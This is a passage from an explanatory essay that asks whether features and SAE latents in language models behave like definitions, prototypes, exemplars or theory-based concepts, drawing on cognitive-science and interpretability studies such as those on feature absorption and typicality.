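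The linguist Ray Jackendoff accepts that some definitions are partial. He analyses RED as a necessary condition, COLOUR, plus a graded condition that picks out a central hue. Laurence and Margolis object that partial definitions don't explain what a concept refers to. If the only condition in DOG is ANIMATE, the concept doesn't exclude cats, and completing the definition brings back the original problems with definitions.

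Subtracting the animal direction from the dog direction in a network always leaves a vector. This vector is a defining condition of DOG only if it has content of its own, which a researcher could check by looking for things other than dogs that it responds to. If it responds only to dogs, she has found the concept DOG again rather than a condition that helps define it.

Definitions also seem to get the reference of some concepts wrong. People who thought smallpox was a divine punishment were mistaken about smallpox, so their concept must have referred to it even though their beliefs did not fit it. Psychologists were more impressed by the finding that people judge some members of a category to be better examples than others, which a definition gives no reason to expect.

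### All and only the members

If a feature works like a definition, it should be active on all the members of its category and on nothing else, so its recall (also called sensitivity) and precision should both be close to 1. This test is necessary but not sufficient, because a bachelor feature could score perfectly if the network had memorised every bachelor in the test passages. Under the theory, the network must also identify bachelors by the conditions in the definition, so a researcher should vary one condition at a time. She could compare two passages that differ only in whether a man has married, or remove an earlier feature for UNMARRIED and see whether the bachelor feature switches off.

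A single unit can implement the definition. Give a ReLU unit three inputs, for ADULT, MALE and UNMARRIED, each with a weight of 1, and add a bias of −2.5:

y = ReLU(ADULT + MALE + UNMARRIED − 2.5)

| ADULT | MALE | UNMARRIED | Total after bias | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | −0.1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

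The first two rows match what a definition predicts, so a network can apply a definition without storing anything like a written rule. The other rows show that the unit only compares a total with a threshold. Three inputs of 0.8 do not activate it, although each condition nearly holds, but inputs of 1, 1 and 0.6 do. An ADULT input of 2 makes up for a missing UNMARRIED. The unit therefore works as a definition only if the earlier parts of the network keep its inputs close to 0 or 1. If the bias were −1.5, any two of the conditions would be enough, and the unit would be more like a prototype. To tell the two theories apart, a researcher has to measure the weights, the bias and the usual range of the inputs.

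The example also doesn't show whether BACHELOR contains its conditions, because the vector that the unit adds to the residual stream may or may not include the MALE direction.

Some exact definitions are too complicated for a single unit. Suppose a unit has to detect same-sex couples from two inputs, one for each partner, with 1 for a man and 0 for a woman. It should be active on (1, 1) and (0, 0) but not on (1, 0) or (0, 1). No choice of weights and bias achieves this, because the first two points have the same average as the last two. The unit's weighted sum therefore has the same average over both pairs, but it would need to be higher over the first. The latents of a standard SAE have the same form as this unit. *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) points out that such a latent is active on one side of a flat boundary, so it suits only concepts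 that a flat boundary can separate from the rest. A single latent may therefore score badly on a concept that has an exact definition.

### Feature absorption

First letters are a good test case because nobody disputes whether "short" begins with S. If a latent misses the word, vague boundaries can't be the reason. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, used first letters to study Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. They prompted the model to name the first letter of a word and trained a linear probe for each letter on the activations at that word. They compared the probes with the best-matching latents in a public collection of SAEs. No SAE did as well as the probes. SAEs with few active latents per token tended to have letter latents with high precision and low recall, and SAEs with many tended to have the reverse.

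In one SAE, the best latent for "begins with S" had an F₁ score of 0.81. It was inactive on "short", although the model could spell the word, and a latent for the word "short" was active instead. This second latent's direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of the main latent's, but the latent was about five times as active, so it added a similar amount of the S direction. Switching it off had a far larger effect on the model's answer than switching off any other latent. When the researchers first removed the part of its direction that matched the S probe, switching off the rest had no significant effect, so they could conclude that the "short" latent had absorbed "begins with S".

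Absorption happens because SAE training penalises activity. Suppose that a parent feature, "begins with S", occurs whenever a child feature, "short", does. With one latent for each, the word "short" activates two latents. The SAE can instead include the parent's direction in the child latent and keep the parent latent inactive on that word. It rebuilds the activation equally well with one active latent. Chanin and colleagues prove that the expected sparsity cost of the two latents is

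p₁₁(2 − δ) + p₁₀

Here p₁₁ is the probability that both features occur, p₁₀ is the probability that only the parent does, and δ is the degree of absorption, from 0 to 1. In the artificial data, the parent occurred 25 per cent of the time and the child 5 per cent, so full absorption lowers the penalty from 0.30 to 0.25. The proof allows the combined direction to be longer than 1. If every direction must have length 1, the child latent must have an activity of √2, or about 1.41, which is still less than the total of 2 without absorption.

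*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) reports the same thing in a small transformer trained on children's stories. An SAE with 300 latents had one that was active on "she", "girl" and names such as "Lily" and "Sue". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent was inactive on "Lily", which had its own latent. Someone who read the general latent's strongest examples and labelled it "words for women and girls" would probably not notice that it was inactive on "Lily".

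To measure how common absorption is, Chanin and colleagues divided the number of clear cases by the number of tokens that the probe classifies correctly. A case is clear only if all the letter's own latents are inactive and one other latent, aligned with the probe, has by far the largest effect on the answer. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and the rate rose with dictionary size and sparsity. The true rate is probably higher, because the measure leaves out cases where several latents share the absorbed direction or the parent latent is weakly active.

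A sparsity penalty can also cause the opposite problem, in which a general latent replaces the specific ones. *HiPACE* (2026) gives a formula for when this lowers the loss. Suppose that k child features are active together and that each adds a component of size α to the direction they share. Giving each child its own latent adds kλ to the loss, where λ is the penalty for one active latent. Using only the shared direction adds λ plus a reconstruction error of kα², which is a smaller total when λ > α²k/(k − 1). An SAE might then have a latent for fruit but none for apples or pears.

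### Attempts at repair

Bussmann and colleagues designed the Matryoshka SAE to prevent absorption. It contains several dictionaries of increasing size, and each larger one includes all the latents of the smaller ones. Training minimizes the sum of their reconstruction errors, so the smallest dictionary has to reconstruct the activation on its own. If the latent for female words is in the smallest dictionary and the "Lily" latent is only in a larger one, the smallest dictionary becomes less accurate when the female-words latent stops firing on "Lily". In artificial data with a known hierarchy, parent latents stayed active alongside their children, whereas in a standard SAE they switched off. On Gemma-2-2B, the method reduced absorption but made reconstruction slightly less accurate. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that separate training runs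 may still produce different latents.

In *Tree SAE*, Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026) build the hierarchy into the SAE, so that a child latent can be active only when its assigned parent is. They tested this on GPT-2 small, a 2019 model. Tree and Matryoshka SAEs both had less absorption than a Top-K SAE, which keeps only the k highest-scoring latents on each token. Another hierarchical design, the Matching Pursuit SAE, had more absorption than the Top-K SAE.

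Cao and colleagues also found that two latents can be active together without being related in meaning. In one of their SAEs, a latent for times such as "today" and "morning" was weakly active wherever a latent for "Republican" and "Democrat" was active. They therefore count a pair as parent and child only if both latents' directions also align with a probe for the child.

These designs make it harder to test whether DOG contains ANIMAL. If the animal latent is the parent of the dog latent in a Tree SAE, the animal latent will be active whenever the dog latent is, regardless of what the model itself does. Testing containment therefore requires evidence from outside the SAE, such as a probe for ANIMAL.

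### Detection, separation and approximation

In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) treat a concept as the set of inputs it applies to, and a latent as the set of inputs on which it is active. They then ask how well the two sets match. They also consider groups of latents, and count a group as active only when every latent in it is active.

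A latent or group detects a concept if it is active on all the concept's members. This is easy to satisfy, since a latent that was always active would detect every concept. Separation also requires the latent or group to be inactive on all the non-members in the data, so it is the definitional test. Approximation is stricter still, requiring a close match over the whole activation space, including regions where the data has no points. A latent might separate tigers from everything else in a collection of photographs and still be active in a large empty region where some unfamiliar animal would fall. Definitions are supposed to cover possible cases as well as actual ones, so approximation is closer to what the theory claims. But some points in activation space may not correspond to any possible input.

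A single ReLU latent can separate a concept's members from non-members only if the two sets' convex hulls don't overlap. A set's convex hull is the smallest region without dents or holes that contains the whole set. For a group of latents that must all be active, the only requirement is that the members' hull contain no non-members. Same-sex couples meet only the second condition. If a and b encode the two partners' sexes as 0 or 1, one latent can compute ReLU(a − b + 0.5) and another ReLU(b − a + 0.5). Both are active when a and b are equal, and one is inactive when they differ.

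How much a group of latents improves on a single one varies widely. Zhang and colleagues raised F₁ from 0.405 with one ReLU latent to 0.887 with seven for an artificial concept surrounded by others. Using five latents instead of one raised F₁ from 0.446 to 0.768 for photographs of tench, a kind of fish, but using three raised it only from 0.541 to 0.590 for sentences from one-star reviews.

Zhang and colleagues also returned to first letters, using 36 SAEs of Gemma-2-2B. For each letter, they took the most selective latent that was active on at least 70 per cent of tokens starting with that letter. Only 5 per cent of these latents closely matched their letter. The latent for B was also active on "getBean" and "listBox", and in general the letter latents favoured tokens with the letter in second place. They conclude that the latents represent something more like "this letter near the start".

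Their results also suggest that the absorbing latent is often not a child of the latent it absorbs from. In one SAE, the latent for S missed 682 tokens that begin with S. A latent for the fragment "st" accounted for 306 of these, or 45 per cent, but it was also active on "estanding", which begins with E. Of all the absorbing latents they examined, 99.99 per cent overlapped with the supposed parent without either set of tokens containing the other, and about half of their tokens did not begin with the letter. The proof by Chanin and colleagues assumes that the child never occurs without the parent. They did find weaker absorption in artificial data where the child occurred alone 5 per cent of the time, but that is far less often than the roughly 50 per cent seen in these latents.

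In Top-K SAEs, the selection step also causes misses. The parent latent usually had a positive score on the tokens it missed, but k other latents scored higher. A researcher should therefore check a latent's score before this step as well as its final activity.

First letters are close to the best case for definitions, because their definitions are exact, the model can usually name a word's first letter, and linear probes recover first letters well. If latents still match these definitions so rarely, a dog latent that misses some dogs is weak evidence that the model's concept DOG lacks a definition. The evidence would be stronger if a probe trained to detect dogs missed the same ones.

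## Testing whether features work like prototypes

People regard a robin as a better example of a bird than a penguin, and they recognise it as a bird more quickly, although a definition of "bird" would treat the two alike. Prototype theorists draw on this to argue that a thing falls under the concept of a bird if it has enough of the attributes typical of birds, such as feathers, flight and song. If a network's bird feature worked this way, it would be active on penguins, but presumably less strongly than on robins.

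### Family resemblance and typicality

In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein asked what all games have in common. He found no attribute that they all share, only overlapping similarities, which he compared to family resemblances. Otsuka (2024) points out in *What Machine Learning Tells Us About the Mathematical Structure of Concepts* that a person may resemble a grandfather on one side and a grandmother on the other, although the two grandparents look nothing alike. Likewise, football and Tetris can both be games because each resembles other games.

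The psychologist Eleanor Rosch turned this idea into experiments in the 1970s. She asked people to rate how typical each item was of its category, for instance how good an example of furniture a chair is. She and Carolyn Mervis also had people list each item's attributes, and scored the items by how many attributes they shared with the rest of the category. People tended to rate the high-scoring items as typical. According to *Varieties of Natural Concepts* (Hampton, 2024), typicality also predicts how quickly people categorise an item, how well they remember it and which generalisations they draw from it.

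Michael Posner and Steven Keele had already shown in 1968 how people might acquire a prototype. They made random patterns of nine dots, distorted them, and taught people to classify the distorted versions. People could later classify the original patterns easily, even though they had never seen them, as one would expect if they had averaged the distorted versions.

People's judgments about category boundaries also seem not to fit definitions. When Hampton interviewed people about eight categories in the 1970s, only half of the categories had attributes that could be necessary for membership, and people could not say which attributes those were. People disagree about borderline cases, and often change their answers when asked again later. They also accept that a child's car seat is a chair and that a chair is furniture, but deny that a car seat is furniture. This would be a logical mistake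 if they were applying definitions, but it makes sense if they are comparing attributes, because a car seat can share enough attributes with chairs, and chairs enough with furniture, without car seats sharing enough with furniture.

### Weighted attributes

Hampton's version of the theory scores a thing by adding up its attributes, each weighted by importance:

S = Σ wᵢxᵢ

Here xᵢ is the degree, from 0 to 1, to which the thing has the i-th attribute, and wᵢ is the weight of that attribute. The thing falls under the concept if S is above a threshold. With some invented weights for BIRD, a robin, a penguin and a bat score as follows:

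| Attribute | Weight | Robin | Penguin | Bat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has feathers | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Lays eggs | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Flies | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Is small | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Sings | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total S | | 10 | 6 | 3 |

With a threshold of 5, the robin and the penguin are both birds, the robin is more typical, and the bat is not a bird.

A linear unit in a network computes just such a sum. Suppose that the vector entering the unit is x = Σ xᵢvᵢ, where vᵢ is the direction that stands for the i-th attribute, and that the unit's input weights form the vector u. Then

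u · x = Σ xᵢ(u · vᵢ)

so the weight of each attribute is the dot product u · vᵢ. The threshold is the unit's bias with its sign reversed. A ReLU unit with a bias of −5 would output 5 for the robin, 1 for the penguin and 0 for the bat. A researcher who has estimated the directions for "has feathers" and "flies" can therefore work out how much each one matters to a bird latent.

With a higher threshold, the same unit behaves like a definition, as the bachelor unit did. If its bias is −9.5, it responds only to things with all five attributes. Changing the weights can have a similar effect. If the weight of feathers is 10 instead of 4 and the bias is −8, everything with feathers activates the unit and nothing else can, since the other four weights add up to only 6. This unit applies a definition with one condition, yet it outputs 8 for the robin and 4 for the penguin, so a graded response is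 poor evidence for a prototype.

Every linear unit computes a weighted sum, so doing so is not evidence that a unit works like a prototype. Prototype theory claims, more specifically, that several attributes have substantial weights and that none is necessary or sufficient alone. If the theory is also supposed to describe a concept that people share, the weights should roughly match the importance people give to each attribute.

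Some prototype theorists measure distance from a typical case instead of adding up attributes. Otsuka gives one such measure, Σ wᵢ|xᵢ(a) − xᵢ(b)|, which adds up the weighted differences between two things a and b. The two versions give different results for extreme cases. If the typical bird is about the size of a robin, then hummingbirds and ostriches are both some distance from it. But a linear unit that gives positive weight to smallness will respond more to a hummingbird than to an otherwise similar bird of typical size. A researcher could distinguish the two versions by testing how a unit responds to birds on both sides of the typical size.

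### Stored examples instead of a summary

Exemplar theorists think that people classify a new animal by how similar it is to individual animals they remember, without needing a summary of the category. On this view, a robin is a typical bird because it resembles many remembered birds, whereas a penguin resembles few. Exemplar theory explains most of the same findings as prototype theory, so typicality alone can't show which theory is right.

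Prototype and exemplar theories lead to different predictions when attributes interact. Douglas Medin and Edward Shoben found in 1988 that people consider metal spoons more typical than wooden ones if the spoons are small, but less typical if they are large. A prototype with a fixed weight for each attribute can't reproduce this, because metal would have to count in favour of a small spoon and against a large one. Stored examples can explain it, since most people have seen plenty of metal teaspoons and large wooden spoons. A single linear unit has the same limitation as fixed weights, unless earlier layers already represent combinations such as "large and wooden". Spoons would therefore be a better test than birds of whether a feature works like a prototype or like a set of examples.

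Whether concepts work like prototypes may have no single answer, even for people. Hampton reports that when participants learn new categories by trial and error in experiments, some look for a rule, some memorise examples, and some fail to learn anything.

### Typicality in the vectors of language models

In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) made the largest comparison with the classic human data. They digitised ratings from two of Rosch's studies and one by Michael McCloskey and Sam Glucksberg, covering a total of 1,049 items in 34 categories, and compared them with the vectors of more than 40 models. For each word, they used the static vector, which the model starts with before any processing, and the contextual vectors at the word in sentences such as "This is a robin."

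To measure agreement about categories, they sorted the vectors into as many clusters as there were human categories and scored the match by adjusted mutual information, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance. The average was about 0.45 for static vectors and 0.55 for contextual vectors at each model's best layer. BERT-large, a small model from 2018 that reads text in both directions, reached 0.60. However, the detailed static scores in the paper's appendix are far lower, between 0.16 and 0.27 for BERT-large and below 0.15 for most models that generate text, so the level of agreement is uncertain.

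For typicality, Shani and colleagues computed the cosine similarity between each item and the name of its category, such as "robin" and "bird", and compared the resulting ranking with the human one. A rank correlation of 1 would mean identical rankings, and 0 would mean unrelated ones. These are some of the figures for the 552 items from Rosch's 1975 study:

| Model | Static vectors | Layer with the best categories |
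|---|---|---|
| Word2Vec (one fixed vector per word) | 0.35 | – |
| CLIP text encoder | 0.32 | 0.06 |
| BERT-large | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.10 | 0.14 |

No Llama, Gemma or Qwen model scored above 0.17 on this dataset with static vectors. CLIP, which learned to match captions with pictures, did better, and reached 0.53 on Rosch's smaller 1973 dataset. Earlier studies summarised in *Basic Category Usage in Vision Language Models* (2025) also generally found stronger typicality effects in models that take both images and text. Shani and colleagues conclude that language models learn the rough boundaries of human categories but miss their internal structure, because training favours compact representations over detailed ones.

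That conclusion goes further than the measurements support. The vector for the word "bird" may not be near the average of the vectors for individual birds, so an item can be close to the prototype without being close to the name. (The paper's main text describes a comparison with the name, but its appendix describes one with the average.) Static vectors are also an odd choice for studying how a large model represents birds, since the model has not yet processed the word.

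In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) repeated the tests with SAE latents, mainly on Gemma 3 270M, a very small model. They measured the similarity of two words as the number of latents active on both, divided by the number active on at least one. The correlations with human typicality were close to zero for most categories. This counts against the simplest way of mapping the theory onto an SAE, which treats latents as the attributes in a prototype, because "robin" should then share more latents with "bird" than "penguin" does. But the measure treated each latent as either on or off, so a latent strongly active on "robin" and weakly active on "penguin" would have counted the same for both.

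Models must contain some information about typicality, because their typicality ratings can resemble human ones. *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* (Pedrotti, Rambelli and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 study in which ChatGPT's ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.60 to 0.64. The weak correlations inside models therefore suggest that typicality is not stored as closeness to the category's name, but they do not show where it is stored.

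### Sorting by the nearest average

In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report a result that looks much better for prototypes. They gave Llama 3 70B a list of descriptions, each followed by an arrow and the matching word, and then a new description followed by an arrow. They took the vector at this last arrow, in the second-to-last layer, as the model's representation of the concept. They used 962 everyday concepts in 23 categories, such as animals and food. To classify a concept, they averaged the vectors of each category's other members and picked the category with the nearest average.

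With 24 example pairs in the prompt, this method matched human categories for 90.64 per cent of the concepts. FastText, an older method that gives each word a fixed vector, matched them for 77.86 per cent. The comparison is somewhat unequal, because Llama received a description of each thing, which could mention its category or its most important attributes, while the FastText vector came from the word alone.

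Xu and colleagues also tried an exemplar method, which gives each concept the category of its nearest neighbour. It was right for 87.46 per cent of concepts, while the prototype method's best score, with 48 example pairs, was 90.87 per cent. This small difference is weak evidence for either theory, because an average is less sensitive to an outlier than a single neighbour is, and exemplar theorists usually assume that people compare a new item with many stored examples. The researchers also applied both methods from outside the model, so the scores show that the vectors could support either kind of categorisation, but not that Llama uses either.

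Another experiment in the same study is more relevant to weighted attributes. Xu and colleagues prompted Llama to rate things on scales such as the size of animals. For each scale, they subtracted the vector for one extreme from the vector for the other, for instance "ant" from "whale", and measured how far along the resulting direction other items lay. Over 52 combinations of category and attribute, the median correlation between these positions and human ratings was 0.817. Llama's vectors can therefore encode the graded attributes that a prototype needs, at least when Llama is prompted about them.

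Pedrotti and colleagues studied narrower categories. They asked 365 Italian speakers to list kinds of 187 ordinary things, such as dogs and drinking glasses, and gave eight open models the same task. They ranked the answers by availability, which depends on how many people gave an answer and how early. Even the best model's top five answers overlapped with the human top five by only 24 per cent. However, when given up to ten human answers, the models could identify which of the 187 categories the answers came from with 84 to 98 per cent accuracy. That task was easy partly because many answers contain the category's name, as "Christmas tree" does.

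To test typicality, Pedrotti and colleagues compared two sentences for each category, such as "X is a type of glass", one with the most available human answer and one with the least. They checked whether the model gave a higher probability to the sentence with the most available answer. Guessing would be right half the time. Llama 3.1 70B was right for 73 per cent of categories with up to five common answers, but only 61 per cent of those with more than ten. Models did better when one answer was much more available than the other. This suggests some sensitivity to typicality, although a sentence can also be more probable just because its words are more common.

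These findings seem to conflict mainly because the researchers measured different things. Xu and colleagues tested whether vectors fall into the right categories, and the vectors could pass that test even if penguins were as close to the average bird as robins are. Shani and colleagues tested the order within each category. The prompts differ too, since "This is a robin" doesn't require the model to do anything with the concept, while the descriptions require it to work out which concept is meant. Sentence probabilities also depend on the whole model rather than any one layer. A fairer comparison would rank Xu and colleagues' vectors by their distance from the category average and compare that ranking with human typicality ratings.

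### Convex regions

The philosopher Peter Gärdenfors proposed a geometric version of the similarity view. He represents things as points in a space whose dimensions are qualities such as hue and size, and holds that natural concepts correspond to convex regions. In a convex region, everything between two members is also a member. If two shades are both red, for example, so are the shades between them.

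Sorting things by their nearest prototype always produces convex regions. A point x is closer to prototype p than to prototype q when

2x · (p − q) > ‖p‖² − ‖q‖²

This condition picks out one side of a flat boundary, and the region where p is the nearest prototype is the overlap of several such sides. The region where a ReLU latent is active is also one side of a flat boundary, so it is convex whatever the latent represents. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) notes that SAE reconstructions lie in a cone because the SAE can add its directions but not subtract them. Such a cone is also convex. Finding convex regions with an SAE therefore reveals little about the model.

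Testing the proposal on the model's own vectors is not much easier. Xu and colleagues took vectors for only 962 concepts from Llama 3 70B, and each vector has 8,192 dimensions. When there are fewer points than dimensions, a flat boundary can separate almost any two groups, including arbitrary ones. A useful test would need many more examples or a space with far fewer dimensions.

### What activation strength means

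Interpretability researchers often treat a latent as either present or absent. *Position* (2025), a paper on the uses of SAEs, defines an interpretable feature as one whose values correspond to "the presence or absence of a single concept". But latents also vary in strength, which a prototype theorist would like to read as typicality. Strength could equally be intensity, meaning how much of the content is present, as when a feature for French is stronger on text that contains more French. It could also be confidence, meaning how strongly the evidence suggests that the content is present.

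Ordinary text makes these hard to separate, but a researcher can write passages that do. Here are three passages for a bird feature, with the strength that each reading predicts:

| Passage | Typicality | Confidence | Intensity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A biology lesson about penguins | Low | High | High |
| A long discussion of whether a blurry photograph shows a robin | High | Low | High |
| An office story that mentions a robin once | High | High | Low |

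She should also compare the feature on words that are equally common, since "robin" and "penguin" differ in frequency as well as typicality.

Typicality is especially easy to confuse with a model's confidence, because models tend to expect typical things. *The One-Word Census* (2026) asked 105 models to name one member of each of 96 categories. In 28 categories, a single answer made up at least 80 per cent of responses, and "oak" and "hammer" each made up 95 per cent in their categories. *Modeling the human lexicon under temperature variations* (2026) found that in word-association tests, the answers a model gives with high probability also tend to be the ones people typically give. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (2025) reports that models' preference for typical words affects how well they distinguish possible events from impossible ones. A bird feature that is stronger on "robin" may therefore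 reflect how much the model expected that word.

An intervention would help show what a feature's strength does. Suppose a researcher slightly raises the strength of the bird feature while a model reads about a penguin. If the model becomes more likely to write that the animal flies, the strength probably works like typicality. If the model gives a higher probability to the animal being a bird, the strength is better read as confidence. If the model just writes more about birds, the strength is better read as intensity. Anthropic's Golden Gate Bridge experiment fits intensity best, but the researchers held the latent at ten times its maximum natural strength, so the result is weak evidence about normal text.

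The SAE can also distort strengths. Some SAEs use the JumpReLU function, which sets a latent to zero unless its score passes a learned threshold. A penguin just below the threshold then looks like a complete non-member, even if its original score was almost as high as other birds' scores. Researchers also choose their own cut-offs when they collect examples. *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models* (2025) describes how the choice of cut-off involves a trade-off between the number of interpretable features found and the quality of their interpretations. A high cut-off may leave only typical members for the person or model that writes the label.

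A latent's large effect on the model doesn't guarantee that it has meaningful content either. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, in affected models, the latents whose removal does the most damage often just help rebuild one dominant direction in the activations. Many of these latents did not reappear when the researchers retrained the SAE from a different random start.

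### Odd numbers

Even if a feature's activation strength did follow typicality, that would not show that the concept is a prototype. Sharon Armstrong, Lila Gleitman and Henry Gleitman (1983) asked people to rate how good an example of an odd number each of several numbers was. People rated 3 as a better example than 447, although they knew that a number is either odd or not. Since ODD NUMBER has an exact definition, graded ratings do not show that a concept lacks one.

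Hampton, who defends prototypes, accepts this point and doesn't use typicality as evidence for them. Some British citizens can be more typical than others, even though citizenship is defined by law. He relies more on vague boundaries and on people's inability to give definitions. In his own data on natural kinds, typicality and membership ratings differ. People rate whales higher for being typical of fish than for being fish, and seahorses lower, apparently because they defer to biologists about membership and judge typicality by resemblance.

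Whales and seahorses would make good test cases for a fish feature. If the feature is stronger on "whale" than on "seahorse" while the model correctly says that whales are not fish, the feature probably tracks resemblance, and something else in the model must determine which animals count as fish. A researcher could also check whether an odd-number feature that is weaker on 447 than on 3 still leads the model to treat both as odd. If so, the differences in strength may not affect whether the model counts a number as odd, as with the imaginary feather detector.

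### Pet fish

The best-known objection to prototypes concerns how they combine. A goldfish is not a very typical pet or a very typical fish, but it is an excellent example of a pet fish. Suppose its typicality is 0.4 as a pet and 0.5 as a fish. Two simple rules for combining prototypes are to take the lower score, which gives 0.4, or to average them, which gives 0.45, but people would rate a goldfish near the top as a pet fish. Jerry Fodor concluded that concepts can't be prototypes, because prototypes don't combine the way concepts do when they form thoughts.

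Jesse Prinz replies that concepts must be able to combine, but need not do so every time. Someone who has seen goldfish can remember what pet fish are like. Only someone without such memories has to construct a prototype from PET and FISH. This seems right about pet fish, but it doesn't explain how people construct prototypes for unfamiliar combinations.

Hampton answers that people first pool the attributes of both concepts, then drop those that don't fit together. The concept of a pet fish keeps having gills and having an owner, but drops living in the ocean, being eaten with chips, and being cuddly. The result is a new prototype, which a goldfish can match better than it matches either of the originals. Hampton also notes that people do not combine concepts by strict logic. In one study, 54 per cent agreed that a lift is a vehicle, while 82 per cent of another group agreed that it is "a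 machine that is also a vehicle". If people were intersecting two sets, they should not accept the narrower category more readily than the broader one. If their combinations do break the rules of intersection, a theory that predicts such errors has an advantage over one that rules them out.

Bolik and colleagues tested something similar in SAEs by adding adjectives to nouns, as in "yellow shovel". Typically, 20 to 60 per cent of the latents that were active on the noun alone switched off, and more did so as they added adjectives. The latents for "yellow shovel" were therefore not just those for "shovel" plus some for "yellow". This differs from the selective dropping that Hampton describes, because being yellow is compatible with everything typical of shovels. Absorption by more specific latents doesn't fully explain the loss, since SAEs designed to reduce absorption showed the same pattern.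 Many of the lost latents had been active on the noun at earlier layers, so the model may still have had the information.

Pooling and dropping attributes also can't explain where new attributes come from. Pet fish live in tanks, which isn't typical of pets or of fish. A researcher could train a probe for "lives in a tank" and apply it to the word "fish" in passages with and without "pet" before it. If the probe responds only to the combination, she could repeat the test with a pet that people rarely write about, such as a squid. The model is very unlikely to have memorised a prototype for "pet squid", so it would have to infer the tank from what it has learned about squid and their owners.

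## Testing whether features depend on theories of the world

Someone who works out that a pet squid needs a tank is using the causal knowledge that squid have gills and that gills only work in water. According to the theory-theory, such knowledge partly defines a concept. If features are like this, a researcher studying a squid feature has to find both the text that activates it and the explanations and predictions it helps the network produce.

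### Concepts as terms in a theory

Psychologists sometimes write as if a concept were a small theory, and sometimes as if it were a term in a theory, as "electron" is in physics. Laurence and Margolis point out that it can't be both, because a theory is built out of concepts. Susan Carey, one of the main theory-theorists, clearly means the second. On her account, concepts are the parts of beliefs, a theory is a larger structure of beliefs with its own explanatory principles, and a concept is identified by its role in that structure. Theory-theorists also disagree about what a theory is. Carey thinks people have only a dozen or so, while for Gregory Murphy and Douglas Medin, nearly any body of knowledge that helps explain things is a theory.

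The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of flu. People know that someone with flu has a virus and a runny nose, and that the virus causes the runny nose. A simple prototype would list only the two attributes. A theory also includes the causal link, from which people can infer that wiping the nose won't cure the flu.

The theory-theory needs the Inferential Model of structure, because if FLU and VIRUS belong to the same theory, each is in the structure of the other, and two things can't both be proper parts of each other. On the Inferential Model, a concept can be active without the other concepts in its structure, so a flu feature that is active without a virus feature is not evidence against the theory-theory.

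Many theory-theorists also accept psychological essentialism, the claim that people assume the members of some categories, especially animals, share a hidden nature that causes their visible attributes. People can assume this without knowing what the nature is. Medin and Andrew Ortony called the assumption an "essence placeholder" because it holds a place for a nature that biology might later identify.

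### Keil's transformation studies

Frank Keil tested children's ideas about hidden natures in a study published in 1989. JoVE, a publisher of filmed experiments, describes the procedure. In one story, doctors shave and dye a raccoon until it is black with a white stripe, and attach containers of foul-smelling liquid. The child sees pictures of the animal before and after, and decides whether it is now a raccoon or a skunk. In another story, the doctors saw off a coffeepot's handle and spout, cut a window in it and fill it with bird food. Half of the 16 stories are about natural kinds and half are about artefacts. An answer scores 1 if the child thinks the thing has changed kind, 2 if she is unsure, and 3 if she thinks it is still the same kind of thing.

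For artefacts, the average score was about 1.25 at every age, so even the oldest children accepted that the coffeepot had become a bird feeder. For animals, the score rose with age. Rose, Jaramillo and colleagues report in *Teleological essentialism across development* that kindergarteners (average age 5.8) thought the raccoon had become a skunk, while fourth graders (average age 9.9) thought it was still a raccoon. Because the older children accepted the coffeepot's change, a general tendency to stick with a thing's original identity can't explain their answers about the raccoon.

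Younger children do better on other tasks. Gelman (2025) reports in *Childhood Essentialism* that by four or five, children deny that a porcupine can turn into a cactus, and expect a rabbit raised by monkeys to prefer carrots to bananas. In an experiment by Gelman and Henry Wellman, which Laurence and Margolis describe, four- and five-year-olds said 72 per cent of the time that something like a dog would change its identity if it lost its insides, and 65 per cent of the time that it would not if it lost its outside, such as the dog's fur. Gelman also notes that young children reason well about an animal once an adult has told them its kind, but often go by appearance when they have to work out the kind themselves.

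It is less clear which hidden attributes matter. Rose and colleagues told 40 children aged 4 to 12 about animals whose purpose changed, such as a bee that now spins webs. This change multiplied the odds that a child would call it the same animal by about 0.22. A change of appearance multiplied them by about 0.15, and the difference between the two effects was within the margin of error. An experimenter who assumes that birth and insides are the hidden attributes that matter to people may therefore miss another, such as purpose.

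### Wrong theories, same concept

The theory-theory has trouble explaining how people whose theories are wrong can share concepts with people who know better. Infants and adults seem to assume that one physical object can't move another without touching it. But physics students learn that any two billiard balls attract each other slightly by gravity. Laurence and Margolis argue that people who haven't learned this still think about physical objects, and can disagree with a physicist about them, so they must share the physicist's concept.

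Theories can also be too sketchy to explain what a concept refers to. Most people believe that something inside dogs makes them dogs and something inside bears makes them bears, but couldn't say what either thing is. These two theories are nearly identical, so they can't explain why DOG refers to dogs and BEAR to bears.

The account may also imply that every change of belief is a change of concept, so that a child who learns that raccoons are active at night would lose her old concept RACCOON. Some philosophers avoid this by distinguishing a concept from the thinker's conceptions, which are the information she stores with it. Her theory is then among her conceptions, so it can change while the concept stays the same. This seems a sensible way to describe people, but it means giving up the claim that the theory makes the concept what it is.

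### Stories for testing a raccoon feature

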